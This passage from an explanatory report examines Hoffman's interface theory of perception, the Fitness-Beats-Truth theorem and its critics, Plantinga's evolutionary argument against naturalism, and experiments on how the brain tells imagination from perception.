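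Donald Hoffman, one of Prakash's co-authors, thinks this is a mistake, because selection favours animals that have offspring, whether or not they see truly. His favourite example is the jewel beetle of Western Australia, which he describes in *There will never be a theory of everything*. The females are dimpled, glossy and brown, and so are some beer bottles. Males that find such a bottle try persistently to mate with it. Their way of recognizing females had worked for thousands of years, although it evidently detects little more than whether something is dimpled, glossy and brown.

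Hoffman believes that human perception works in much the same way, and compares it to a computer desktop. The icon for a file may be blue and in a corner of the screen, but the file is neither blue nor in a corner. The icon lets people use the file without knowing anything about circuits. According to his interface theory of perception, space and time are our desktop and physical objects are icons on it. This goes much further than saying that perception is an inference. The viewer of the shaded disc might mistake a dent for a bump, but if Hoffman is right, the world may not contain discs, lamps or even space.

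### Nuts, berries and leaves

The main mathematical support for the theory is the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem. It begins with a set W of world states, such as the amounts of food a territory might hold, and a finite set X of sensory states, which are the signals an organism can receive. A perceptual map determines which signal each world state produces, or how probable each signal is. A payoff function f assigns each world state a number, zero or higher, for what the organism gains there. Payoffs also depend on the organism, its condition and its activity, so the theorem holds these fixed. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of eucalyptus leaves, which feed a hungry koala but poison a hungry person.

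The organism receives a signal from each of several territories and has to pick one territory. It can use either of two strategies. In both, it knows the prior, the perceptual map and the payoffs, and uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each world state is.

- The "truth" strategy finds the most probable world state for each signal and looks up its payoff. It picks the signal for which this payoff is highest.
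- The "fitness-only" strategy works out the expected payoff of each signal, F(x) = Σ p(w | x) × f(w), which is the average payoff over all the world states, weighted by their probabilities. It picks the signal with the highest average.

The paper gives an example with three unnamed foods and two unnamed signals. In this report, the foods are nuts, berries and leaves, and the signals are a strong smell and a weak one.

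| Food | Prior | Chance of a strong smell | Chance of a weak smell | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| Berry | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Leaf | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

By Bayes' rule, something with a strong smell is a nut with probability 1/13, a berry with probability 9/13 and a leaf with probability 3/13. For a weak smell the probabilities are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The truth strategy therefore takes the strong smell for a berry, worth 4, and the weak smell for a leaf, worth 3, and eats whatever smells strong. But the expected payoffs are

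strong smell: 1/13 × 20 + 9/13 × 4 + 3/13 × 3 = 5

weak smell: 1/5 × 20 + 1/5 × 4 + 3/5 × 3 = 6.6

An organism that follows the fitness-only strategy eats whatever smells weak and gets 6.6 on average. One that follows the truth strategy does worse, getting 5.

The theorem generalizes from this example. In a very large population, one strategy drives another to extinction if it earns at least as much against either kind of opponent and more against at least one of them. Prakash and colleagues claim that, over all possible payoff functions and priors, the probability that fitness-only beats truth in this way is at least

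(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1)

where |X| is the number of sensory states. That comes to a half with five signals, 0.8 with eleven and 0.98 with 101. The result covers infinite populations and large enough finite ones. It assumes that payoffs and priors have no particular relation to each other, and it allows payoffs to jump wildly from one world state to the next. (With only two signals, as in the food example, the formula gives −1 and guarantees nothing.)

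Half of the proof is almost immediate. The fitness-only strategy picks the signal with the highest expected payoff, so no other way of choosing among the same signals can do better on average. The other half, which estimates how often the two strategies choose differently, is much less secure. In the 2017 draft, Prakash and colleagues count n cases in which the strategies agree on one of n signals, and divide by the n(n − 1)/2 ways of pairing the signals. But those pairs contain only different signals, so they don't include the cases of agreement, and for two signals the calculation gives agreement a probability of 2. How often the strategies agree depends on how much the signals reveal. If each signal came from just one world state, the most probable state would be the only one, and the strategies would agree every time.

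### What the winning strategy knows

The winners in the theorem still use information about the world. The fitness-only strategy chose the weak smell because it calculated, from the same prior and likelihoods as the truth strategy, that one weak-smelling thing in five is a nut. The truth strategy also calculated this figure but discarded it after settling on "leaf".

Someone who cares about the truth doesn't have to ignore less likely possibilities. A person who thinks a frozen lake will probably hold their weight may still walk round it without believing that the ice is thin. "Probably a leaf, possibly a nut" is also a more accurate description of the food than "a leaf". The example therefore compares a good and a bad way of using the same information, and the bad one fails only because nuts are so valuable. If a nut were worth less than 7, the strong smell would have the higher expected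 payoff and the truth strategy would make the better choice.

Prakash and colleagues say they had to put the strategies on the same footing so they could compete directly. In the 2021 version, they state that if perception involves inferring states of the objective world, then a strategy that ignores the "true" state and maximizes expected payoff does better. They conclude that the inference must instead take place among the organism's own representations. This does not seem to follow, since the winning strategy needs the probabilities of nuts, berries and leaves to calculate expected payoffs.

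A defender could answer that evolution can skip the calculation and give the organism a liking for weak smells. This would work only as long as the payoffs stayed the same. Suppose the organism has eaten so many nuts that another one is worth nothing. The expected payoff is now about 3.5 for the strong smell and 2.6 for the weak one, so the organism should switch to the strong one. An organism that still has the probabilities can work this out, whereas one with a fixed liking for weak smells will go on eating leaves. Prakash and colleagues say that their theorem also holds when payoffs change. This is true for a strategy that recalculates its averages each time, but such a strategy has to keep track of what is in the world.

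### Payoffs that rise and then fall

The second argument for the interface theory concerns the perceptual map rather than the choice that follows it. Prakash, Fields and colleagues call a perception veridical if it preserves a structure in the world, as hearing does when stronger sound waves sound louder. They argue that evolution will preserve such an order only if the payoffs follow it too. Often the payoffs don't, since too little or too much oxygen can kill a person, as can too little or too much blood sugar.

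They also try to show that payoffs that follow the order are extremely rare. With ten possible amounts of salt and ten possible payoffs, about 6.5 billion payoff functions reach the highest payoff for at least one amount. Fewer than 100,000 of these never change direction as the amount increases. With more amounts and payoffs, the share shrinks towards zero.

The count is correct, but it treats every function as equally likely. In nearly all of them, each extra gram of salt changes the payoff unpredictably. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, point out that perceiving salt would be useless in such a world. Any animal that has evolved a sense of salt must live where similar amounts usually have similar payoffs. Prakash and colleagues defend equal weights as the only unbiased choice and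 doubt that anyone could justify different ones, but the fact that animals evolved a sense of salt seems to justify giving more weight to functions in which similar amounts have similar payoffs.

Payoffs that rise smoothly to a peak and then fall are more realistic and make a better case for the interface theory. But the vision scientist Barton Anderson, one of the critics Berke and colleagues cite, argues that they count against it. If an animal's sense of salt followed the payoffs, a shortage would feel the same as an excess. The animal could tell that something was wrong, but not whether to look for salt or water. To correct the problem, it needs a sense that increases steadily with the amount of salt and a preference for a level in the middle.

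Anderson thinks Hoffman's evolutionary games miss this because the creatures in them adapt only from one generation to the next, never within their own lives. Hoffman could give the animal separate icons for "too little" and "too much", but the animal would then learn from them whether the salt was below or above the ideal, which is a fact about the salt.

### A frog with two things to do

Berke and colleagues develop a related objection using the example of a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs do best at a medium level of salt. If the frog can see only two colours, it seems best for medium pools to look green and all the others red. But the frog also eats fly larvae, which live in fresher water, and these colours are nearly useless for finding them.

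In a hypothetical example, eleven pools are numbered from freshest to saltiest. Their payoffs for egg-laying, taken from an illustration by Berke and colleagues, are 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. Pools 2 to 5 also contain larvae worth 20, and the rest contain none. The frog knows which colour is better for each task and picks a pool of that colour at random.

| How the pools look | Average payoff for eggs | Average payoff for food | Total |
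|---|---|---|---|
| Pools 4 to 8 green, the rest red | 17.6 | 8 | 25.6 |
| Pools 1 to 5 red, pools 6 to 11 green | 11 | 16 | 27 |

The first frog's eyes are better suited to laying eggs, but the second frog does better overall because it can tell from the colours it sees whether a pool is fresh or salty, and it can use this information for both tasks.

To test whether evolution would produce such eyes, Berke and colleagues adapted Hoffman's simulations. Each began with 1,000 agents that saw eleven amounts of a resource in two randomly assigned colours. The agents made 100 choices, and those that earned more had more offspring, with occasional mutations, over 1,500 generations. A colour scheme counted as veridical if all the amounts of one colour were smaller than all the amounts of the other. Only about one in a hundred possible schemes is veridical. They excluded payoffs that only rise or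 only fall as the amount increases, because these trivially favour veridical schemes.

With a single task, a veridical scheme was the most common at the end of only 8% of the simulations, much as Hoffman had found. The figure rose to 12% with five tasks, over half with 200 and 97% with 2,000. The tasks were drawn at random, so many in these large sets were nearly the same. With just two very different tasks, veridical schemes won every time. Even when the payoffs overlapped by half, they won in 91% of the simulations.

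The result depends on an agent seeing the same colours whatever it is trying to do. If the pools looked a different colour to the frog when it got hungry, it could have a separate interface for each task. Berke and colleagues think human vision doesn't work like this. The two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after one has measured them and found them equal, and an apple doesn't look different when one decides to throw it. But they admit that psychologists still disagree about how far goals and beliefs affect perception. If fear can make a neutral face look angry, as in Siegel's story about Jill, perception is not completely separate from the perceiver's state of mind. An organism could also avoid the pressure toward true perception by perceiving more dimensions than it has tasks, since it could then use a different dimension for each task.

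"Veridical" also means very little here. The second frog can tell fresh pools from salty ones and nothing more. The simulations assume that the world contains amounts that can be ordered, so they can't show that it does, or that space and objects exist when nobody is looking. They do undermine Hoffman's reason for thinking the opposite, because his own simulations start from the same assumption. Some of his simulations also have a flaw in their setup. Allan (2022), in *Hoffman's Conscious Realism*, notes that the creatures with veridical perception saw four colours in equal bands, so the border between two bands fell exactly on the best amounts. With three or five bands, one colour would have covered the best amounts.

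### What the frog's green stands for

Whether the first frog sees falsely depends on what green represents. The frog's perception is accurate if green means "medium salt" or "good for eggs", and misleading only if it means something like "saltier than red". Jonathan Cohen (not the Cohen of the red table) argues in *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception* (2015) that Hoffman's case rests on misunderstandings of what perceptions represent. Nobody can say whether a perception is true without first saying what it represents, and on one natural reading Hoffman's winning creatures perceive payoffs truly.

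Hoffman and Cohen continued their dispute in *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports. Hoffman replied that logicians can reject a fallacy without knowing what its sentences are about, and engineers can correct errors in a message without reading it. Cohen answered that engineers still have to decide which differences count. In the signal "one if by land, two if by sea", for example, every sea route counts as the same message. In one of Hoffman's games, robots look for cans, and the game doesn't determine whether their colours stand for the number of cans or for payoffs. If they stand for the number of cans, four and five need different colours, but if they stand for payoffs, four and five may share one.

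Hoffman also replied that payoffs can't be what perception truly represents, because they would cease to exist without the organism. Cohen pointed out that his own hand would also cease to exist without him, yet he can see it.

Cohen seems to have the stronger argument about the word "veridical", but that may not comfort anyone who hoped to learn what the world is like. A frog that accurately perceived "good for eggs" and "bad for eggs", and nothing else, would never be wrong but would know almost nothing about water. To be informative, perception has to be detailed as well as accurate, and the simulations with several tasks explain the need for detail.

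### Using evolution against the senses

Even if the theorem were sound, Hoffman would still face the objection that he undermines his own evidence. Biologists learned about natural selection by looking at finches, fossils and DNA, but Hoffman holds that DNA doesn't exist when nobody perceives it. Allan argues that correct mathematics can't repair a theory built on observations that don't match reality.

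Hoffman and his colleagues have given several answers. One is that the theorem needs only the "algorithmic core" of evolution (variation, selection and retention), not any claim about organisms or DNA. This answer works for the mathematics, which holds for anything that copies itself with variations. But applying the theorem to human perception requires knowing that human perception evolved this way, and the evidence for that includes fossils and DNA. The examples of payoffs that rise and fall also come from observation, since nobody could work out how much oxygen people need from mathematics alone.

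Hoffman also says that his critics misunderstand what theories are. In his view, a scientific theory is a provisional model that helps scientists find its replacement, so evolutionary theory can lead to its own replacement. In an earlier paper that Allan quotes, he calls theories ladders that we sometimes kick away. Astronomers, for example, used Newton's theory to calculate how Mercury's orbit should shift, found that it shifted slightly more, and later replaced the theory with Einstein's. But they kept their observations of Mercury, and Einstein's theory explains why Newton's had worked so well. Hoffman likewise needs a deeper theory that explains why biology is so successful if there are no organisms of the kind it describes. Until he has one, discarding evolutionary theory leaves his conclusion without support.

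The desktop comparison gives Hoffman a better defence. People can learn a lot about their computers from the screen alone, for instance that dragging a file to the bin deletes it. Biologists could likewise discover reliable patterns among icons that looked nothing like what lay behind them. Allan claims that Hoffman can't consistently say both that perception supports evolution and that evolution drives out true perception. On this defence he can, if "true" means resembling the world. But the evidence then supports evolution as a theory about how icons behave, and Hoffman needs a further argument to show that the same process produced the interface.

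Allan also considers reading Hoffman's argument as a reductio ad absurdum, which assumes a view to show that it leads to something unacceptable. Hoffman could then tell realists who trust their senses because they think evolution made them accurate that their own theory of evolution implies it didn't. He would need to assume the theory only for the sake of argument, as in Russell's argument about physics. If the theorem proved what Hoffman thinks it does, realists would have to stop using evolution to defend perception.

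A reductio would also be limited, because it shows that some assumptions conflict but not which of them to give up. Allan notes that even if all our perceptions misrepresented physical objects, such objects could still exist. A reductio can't establish Hoffman's own view, conscious realism, which holds that the world consists entirely of conscious agents.

Hoffman has to trust mathematics to make his argument. In the discussion at Leiter Reports, Pendaran Roberts asks why he should. If selection favours useful perceptions over true ones, it would presumably favour useful ways of thinking too, including mathematical ones. Hoffman has suggested that selection may favour accurate mathematics. Roberts doubts that anyone could test this without relying on mathematics and logic, and compares such a test to checking a clock against a second clock that was set from the first.

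### Plantinga's argument against naturalism

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga had already turned this wider worry into an argument against naturalism in the early 1990s. He defines naturalism as the view that there is no God or anything like God. His argument covers all of a person's faculties, including reasoning and memory.

1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that human faculties are reliable is low, or nobody can say what it is.
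2. Someone who accepts both and sees this has a defeater for the belief that their own faculties are reliable.
3. They then also have a defeater for everything those faculties have led them to believe, including naturalism and evolution.
4. So nobody who sees this can reasonably believe both.

Plantinga does not object to evolution itself, which he thinks God could have guided. Unlike Hoffman, who wants to keep his own conclusion about perception, Plantinga wants his readers to give up one of the assumptions that led to the problem.

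To support the first step, Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who meets a tiger. Paul needs to run away, but he needn't believe that tigers are dangerous. He might want to stroke the tiger and believe that running away is the best way to do it. Many false beliefs would produce the same useful behaviour if he had suitable desires, and selection acts only on the behaviour. Plantinga therefore suggests that a naturalist should give each belief about an even chance of being true. If someone has 100 independent beliefs, the probability that at least 75 are true is then about 3 in 10 million.

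That calculation proves much less than it seems to, because beliefs that come from the same pair of eyes aren't independent. If the eyes are good, most of those beliefs will be true. Paul's story also covers only one occasion. If he wants to warn his children, follow the tiger's tracks or trap it, he needs a different absurd desire each time to make his false belief useful. The frog had a similar problem when it had to use the same colours for eggs and for food. A true belief about what tigers do would help Paul in all these cases, so selection for behaviour is also, to some extent, selection for true beliefs about things like tigers.

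Another reply is that Paul may be unable to have the beliefs described in the story. Some naturalists think that what a mental state is about depends on what normally causes it and what it helps the organism to do. On this view, if something in Paul's brain regularly responds to predators and makes him flee, it represents danger, however oddly he might describe it. Widespread error about everyday dangers would then be much less likely. Plantinga doubts that naturalists can explain how a belief's content, rather than the brain processes that go with it, affects behaviour. These naturalists disagree, and the dispute is part of a larger one about how minds fit into the physical world.

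Neither reply does much to support beliefs that made no difference to our ancestors' survival. Avoiding tigers requires no view about whether God exists, so selection gives little direct reason to trust people's opinions about naturalism. A naturalist can say that people reach such opinions by extending abilities that work well elsewhere, and that science has added ways of catching mistakes. But this defence is weaker than the one for trusting our perception of a tiger.

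The second step can also be challenged. Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober argued in 1998 that a low probability given naturalism and evolution alone needn't give anyone a defeater, because people have other information. If all one knows about a stranger is that few people in her population speak Finnish, she probably doesn't speak it, but anyone who has just heard her speak it fluently can ignore that statistic.

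Plantinga answers that nobody can use this method on their own faculties. He compares the naturalist to someone who has taken a drug that destroys most people's ability to reason, and who then reasons that they must be one of the few it didn't affect. This is a fair reply if the naturalist already has a serious reason for doubt, as the man in Wright's drug trial did, but it can't help establish that such a reason exists. If selection has some tendency to produce accurate eyes and memories, as the case of the frog suggests, naturalists are in Alston's position rather than that of someone who has taken the drug. They have to rely on their senses and reasoning without being able to prove them reliable from outside.

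Plantinga doesn't escape that position by believing in God. He can say that a good God would want people to have reliable minds, so theism, unlike naturalism, gives people no reason to distrust their minds. But he has to use his mind to decide what a good God would want, just as Descartes had to use his reason to prove that God would not deceive him.

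## Telling an imagined pattern from a shown one

Paul, the prehistoric man in Plantinga's story, would be safer if he could picture a tiger as well as see one, because he could work out where to set a trap. But he would be worse off if he ran away from every tiger he pictured. Anyone who can imagine has to distinguish between signals from outside and signals the mind has generated. This is called reality monitoring, though some psychologists use that term only for memories and say "reality testing" when the experience is happening now.

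*Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) explains why imagination can be hard to tell from perception, using the example of someone who wonders whether a couch will fit through the front door. Turning the couch round in imagination helps only if the imagined couch behaves as a real one would, so the person has to draw on what they have learned from seeing and moving things. The brain could keep a second copy of the whole perceptual system just for imagining, which would prevent confusion but be very wasteful. Copying only the look of the couch wouldn't be enough, just as a camera pointed at a video game can't show what happens next, because it doesn't contain the game's rules. It is more efficient to imagine with the same system that perceives, but activity in that system then no longer guarantees that anything is there.

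Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that detail and intention can each make imagination or perception more likely, but that neither separates the two in every case. Imagined things usually have less detail, but someone imagining whether a couch will fit through a door may also picture its colour, which doesn't matter. People usually imagine things on purpose, but some images come to mind uninvited, and people also direct their perception on purpose when they pay attention.

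### Perky's hidden projector

In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a spot on a wall. Without telling them, she used a magic lantern, an early slide projector, to cast dim pictures of the same objects there. All the participants mistook the pictures for their own imagination, and one remark from the study was "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real".

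Perky's experiment suggests that seeing and imagining can be similar enough for people to confuse them. It also suggests how the brain might normally tell them apart. When people move, their brains seem to predict the resulting sensations and dampen them, so that they don't mistake their own movements for changes in the world. The brain might likewise discount any signal that matches what a person is trying to imagine. In the experiment, the real pictures matched what people were trying to imagine, so the brain would have wrongly discounted them too.

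Later researchers had mixed success in repeating Perky's result. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is it real or imagined?* (2023), some of them tested each person many times, which spoils the experiment because people change their answers once they know what it is about. Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues found the opposite effect in *Mistaking imagination for reality* (2021). In three experiments, people looking for a faint pattern were more ready to report seeing it when they imagined that same pattern, but not when they imagined a different one. Expecting to see the pattern didn't account for this.

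### One critical trial per person

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided the problem of repeated testing by recruiting 400 people online and giving each only one trial that mattered. They looked at flickering noise and imagined a grating, a patch of parallel stripes, tilted to the left or the right. After each of ten trials, they rated the vividness of their imagery from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, without warning, a real grating slowly appeared in the noise until it was just visible. For some people it had the tilt they were imagining, and for others the opposite tilt. After rating their imagery as usual, they said whether a grating had been on the screen or they had only imagined it.

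Dijkstra and Fleming compared three models. Here X is the strength of the signal from the screen, V is the strength of the imagery, and P is the strength of the signal the person uses to decide whether a grating is real. The constant α is the weight given to the signal from the screen.

| Model | Signal used to decide | "Real" answers when the tilts match | Vividness among people who answer "real" |
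|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sources | P = X | No more or fewer than when they differ | The same as among other people |
| Perky's effect | P = αX − V | Fewer | Lower |
| Mixed sources | P = αX + V | More | Higher |

In the first model, people never confuse the imagined signal with the seen one. In the second, they subtract what they are imagining from what they see. In the third, the two signals add up to a single experience, which determines both the vividness rating and the decision about what is real.

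The results fitted the third model. When the grating matched what people were imagining, 41% said it was real, compared with 25% when it didn't match. In the matching group, those who called it real also rated their imagery as more vivid on average, at 3.12 against 2.16 for the rest. Participants may have rated the grating on the screen by mistake when asked about their imagery, so Dijkstra and Fleming ran a second experiment with 339 people in which the tenth trial contained only noise. About 40 people, or 12%, still reported a real grating. Their average vividness rating was 2.8, compared with 2.29 for those who correctly said they had imagined it.

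The gap between 0.41 and 0.25 could be wider because of who was excluded. Dijkstra and Fleming left out 36 people who reported the wrong tilt, because it was unclear what their answers meant. Someone in the mismatched group who mistook an imagined grating for a real one would have reported the wrong tilt and been excluded. In the matched group, the same mistake would have counted as correctly seeing the grating. But people who made this mistake would still have confused imagination with reality, which the model of separate sources rules out. The second experiment doesn't have this problem, since there was no real grating to identify.

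The top of the vividness scale was "as vivid as real seeing", so people who believed they were seeing something real had reason to choose a high number. They rated vividness before they were asked whether the grating was real, which makes it less likely that they were trying to make their answers match, but the two answers may still measure nearly the same thing.

### A threshold for what counts as real

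The model of mixed sources needs a rule for deciding whether an experience is real or imagined from its strength, P. Dijkstra and Fleming take this rule from signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether a faint signal is present in noise. Signals vary randomly from moment to moment, and a person says "yes" when the strength passes some threshold. In the model, a person takes an experience to be real if P is above a reality threshold, and imagined otherwise. This works in ordinary life because imagery is usually much weaker than perception.

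A simplified version of the model shows how the mistakes arise. Suppose a real grating adds 1 to the average strength of the signal and imagery adds an amount that depends on the person. Both contributions vary randomly around their averages with a standard deviation of 1, so their sum has a standard deviation of about 1.41. The threshold is 2.5, the value in Dijkstra and Fleming's simulations. The last column assumes that a matching grating is present half the time.

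| Average strength of imagery | "Real" with nothing there | "Real" with a matching grating | Chance that a "real" answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 14% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 24% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 50% | 68% |
| 2.5 | 50% | 76% | 60% |

As imagery gets stronger, people detect more of the real gratings but also report more that aren't there, so their experience of seeing a grating becomes weaker evidence that it exists. When someone isn't imagining anything, the experience is 3.7 times as likely to pass the threshold with a grating as without one, but with the strongest imagery in the table, it is only about 1.5 times as likely. With strong enough imagery, the experience would pass nearly every time and the ratio would approach 1, as it did when Roxanne compared her fuel gauge with itself.

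A person who knew how much their imagery added could correct for it. With imagery of 1.5, they could raise the threshold from 2.5 to 4, and their answers would be as accurate as in the first row. Some people may do something like this. In the first experiment, people in the matching group who wrongly dismissed the real grating as imagination had reported more vivid imagery on the earlier trials than those who recognized it. With one fixed threshold for everyone, vivid imagery should have made them more likely to call it real. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imagery makes it harder to find a threshold that cleanly separates real gratings from imagined ones. That would explain mistakes in both directions, but it also means that we can't predict a person's answer from the strength of the signal without knowing their threshold.

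A movable threshold could also explain what happened to Perky's participants. Hardly anyone in 1910 expected pictures to appear on a wall, so they may have needed a very strong experience before believing that a picture was real. People who grew up with screens may need a weaker one. Dijkstra and Fleming also consider that Perky's result could have been a fluke, since her sample was small, or that her participants did experience the pictures as real but concluded that they must be imagining them. The model is compatible with all of these explanations, so it is harder to refute unless somebody measures the threshold separately.

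### Confidence that follows the error

People might make these mistakes and still sense that something is wrong. In a lucid dream, for example, the scene feels real but the dreamer knows that it isn't. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) tested for this kind of insight in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*. Their participants looked for faint gratings, which were present on half the trials, while imagining the same grating, a grating with the opposite tilt, or nothing. After each trial they said whether a grating had been there and rated their confidence on a slider. The analysis covered 102 people in the first experiment and 111 in the second.

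To separate how well people detect something from how ready they are to report it, signal detection theory uses two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the share of real gratings a person reports, and FA is the share of empty trials on which they report one. The function z converts a share into a distance on a bell curve. A high d′ means the person can tell the two kinds of trial apart. The criterion, c, is low for a person who readily says "yes". When people imagined the same grating, they reported gratings more often. Their average criterion fell from 0.22 to 0.01 in the first experiment and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the second, while d′ didn't change significantly.

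If participants had known how imagining affected them, they should have trusted their "yes" answers less on those trials. Dijkstra and colleagues modelled this insight with two more cutoffs, one for a confident "yes" and one for a confident "no". In their simulations, a person who isn't imagining says "yes" above 0.2, is confident of it above 1, and is confident of a "no" below −0.6. Both confidence cutoffs are 0.8 away from the first. Imagining the grating lowers the first cutoff to 0. A person without insight lowers the other two by the same amount, to 0.8 and −0.8, so the distances stay equal. A person with full insight leaves them at 1 and −0.6, so the confident "yes" cutoff is now 0.4 farther from the first than the confident "no" cutoff is.

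The estimated difference between the distances was −0.07 in the first experiment (most plausible values −0.33 to 0.22) and −0.14 in the second (−0.44 to 0.15). These results fit poorly with full insight but don't rule out a little. In the second experiment, people were slightly more confident in their "yes" answers when imagining the grating. A simpler analysis of the confidence ratings showed no clear effect in the first experiment, and Dijkstra and colleagues call that kind of analysis inconclusive overall.

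People might say "yes" more often because imagining makes the grating look stronger, or because it makes them more willing to say it. Both would lower the criterion, c, so c can't distinguish between them. The confidence ratings also help here. Someone who had only become less cautious could have stayed equally confident, but the participants' confidence changed with their answers, as it would if the screen really looked different to them.

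At the end, many participants could describe the bias correctly. In the first experiment, 24 of the 51 people who answered the question thought imagining had affected what they saw, 19 were unsure and 8 thought it hadn't. In the second, the average answer was 68 on a scale where 50 meant "no effect" and 100 meant that imagining the same grating had made them more likely to report one. But people's answers didn't reliably match how much imagining had affected them, and weren't related to their confidence on individual trials.

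They may have worked this out from general knowledge about imagination rather than from noticing their mistakes. Similarly, the viewer of the shaded disc can know that one percept in ten is wrong without knowing which one. General knowledge can still help if people get a chance to apply it. Dijkstra and colleagues mention an experiment in which people first learned how a visual illusion worked. When asked what they saw, they reported the illusion, but when asked what they believed was on the screen, they took the illusion into account. The participants with the gratings had to answer whether a grating was on the screen, and they could have taken this as a question about what they saw or what they believed.

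### Recording a brain while it imagines

If seeing and imagining add up to a single signal, this should happen somewhere in the brain. In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, published in *Neuron* in 2025, Dijkstra and colleagues looked for the place with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow. People in the scanner imagined stripes tilted to the left or right while watching a noisy screen, then said whether it had shown real stripes, which it did on half the trials. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* reports that people again saw the pattern more often when they were imagining it, even when it wasn't there, and that a matching pattern on the screen made their imagery more vivid.

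Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region low on each side of the brain that helps process what people see, rose with the combined strength of seeing and imagining. This activity predicted, from trial to trial, when a person would confuse the two. A network towards the front of the brain, including the anterior insula, reflected the yes-or-no decision. The researchers think this network compares fusiform activity with a threshold.

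An older study of memory implicates the same region. In *Neural Processes Underlying Memory Attribution on a Reality monitoring Task*, 16 participants read the names of objects and pictured each one, and half the names were followed by a photograph. Later, in a scanner, they tried to remember which objects had come with a photograph. The fusiform gyrus was more active when they thought they had seen a photograph, whether or not they were right.

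These are correlations, so the activity might result from the belief that something is real rather than cause that belief. Dijkstra told Scientific American that her team plans to stimulate the fusiform gyrus to see whether this makes things seem more or less real, but that doing so will be technically very difficult. An fMRI scan also averages over many thousands of nerve cells, so seeing and imagining could activate the same region while using different cells within it, as the model of separate sources would predict.

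For *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects* (Science, 2026), Varun Wadia and colleagues recorded single neurons in 16 epilepsy patients. The patients already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could find the source of their seizures. The team used these electrodes to record more than 700 neurons in the ventral temporal cortex, which contains the fusiform gyrus, while the patients looked at hundreds of pictures of faces, animals, plants, words and small objects.

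About 80% of the neurons that responded to pictures used what the researchers call an axis code. One axis might run from round, smooth things to long, spiky ones. A neuron tuned to it would fire a little for an orange, more for a bottle and most for a cactus. Each neuron has its own axis, and together their firing rates specify what the object looks like. The real axes may not have simple names, because the team derived them from the features that an artificial neural network uses to recognize pictures.

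Some of the patients, six according to Particle.news, then closed their eyes and imagined objects they had seen. Wadia and colleagues recorded 107 axis-tuned neurons during this task and found that 43 became active again. These neurons fired in proportion to the imagined object's position on the same axis as before, so the researchers could reconstruct what a patient was imagining. Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, call this rare evidence from single neurons that imagery reuses the code for perception. The finding makes it much less plausible that the two are completely separate.

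The study's implications for the idea of a threshold are less clear. Wadia told Michigan Public that the neurons reactivated "with roughly equal strength", which seems to conflict with the claim that imagery is weaker. But 64 of the 107 neurons didn't reactivate. If each active neuron contributed equally, the total activity during imagery would be about 40% of the total during perception, and a region that added up the activity could still tell them apart. A region that registered which neurons were silent could also do so without measuring strength. The researchers could easily tell from the recordings whether a patient was seeing or imagining an object, but that doesn't show that the brain uses the difference.

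### Four accounts of the cue

A threshold on strength is the simplest account, but strength alone doesn't always separate what people see from what they imagine. A star at dusk is barely visible, yet people don't usually think they are imagining it, and someone who pictures a bright red apple doesn't usually reach for it. The account can explain such cases if the threshold is lower for someone looking at the sky than for someone daydreaming, but then something besides strength must set the threshold. Dijkstra accepts part of this. She told Scientific American that a very vivid pink elephant probably still wouldn't seem real because people know there are no pink elephants, and that her team was running an experiment on such effects of context.

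People could use their intention to imagine something as a cue that the image is imagined. The 2023 experiment is strong evidence against one version of this idea, in which the brain subtracts whatever a person means to imagine, because subtraction would have made matching gratings harder to accept as real. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that such subtraction is useful for movements, which produce sensations as strong as those with an outside cause, and mostly unnecessary for weak visual images. But all their participants were imagining on purpose, so researchers would have to compare deliberate images with equally vivid involuntary ones to find out whether intention helps at all. Researchers also don't know how the brain starts to imagine. Caltech's *Imagine that brain uses neurons from vision system when forming mental imagery* says that Wadia's team still has to find the source of the signal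 that reactivates the neurons.

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau proposes that the brain has a dedicated signal for reality monitoring. In his theory, circuits at the front of the brain assess whether activity in the visual system reflects something real or is noise, and people consciously experience what passes this test. Two equally vivid experiences could therefore differ in whether they seemed real. Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, describe the Neuron study as showing that higher brain regions monitor specific signals in the fusiform gyrus. This fits both Lau's theory and Dijkstra and Fleming's, because in both a higher region monitors the visual system. The theories differ on whether that region uses vividness or something else to judge what is real.

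Supporters of the rival theories are now working together to settle this. *How does your brain know what's real?* (Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues, May 2026) presents early results from two existing sets of fMRI scans of people seeing and imagining objects. The team used a statistical method to make activity during imagery resemble activity during perception as closely as possible. They then looked for regions where this made overall activity more similar but made it no easier to tell which object the person had in mind. Such a region might register whether an experience is real without representing its content. They found candidates in the frontal and parietal lobes and at the back of the brain on the left. However, seeing also differs from imagining in vividness and effort, so these regions could be tracking one of those instead. The team presents the results as a starting point for a direct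 test.

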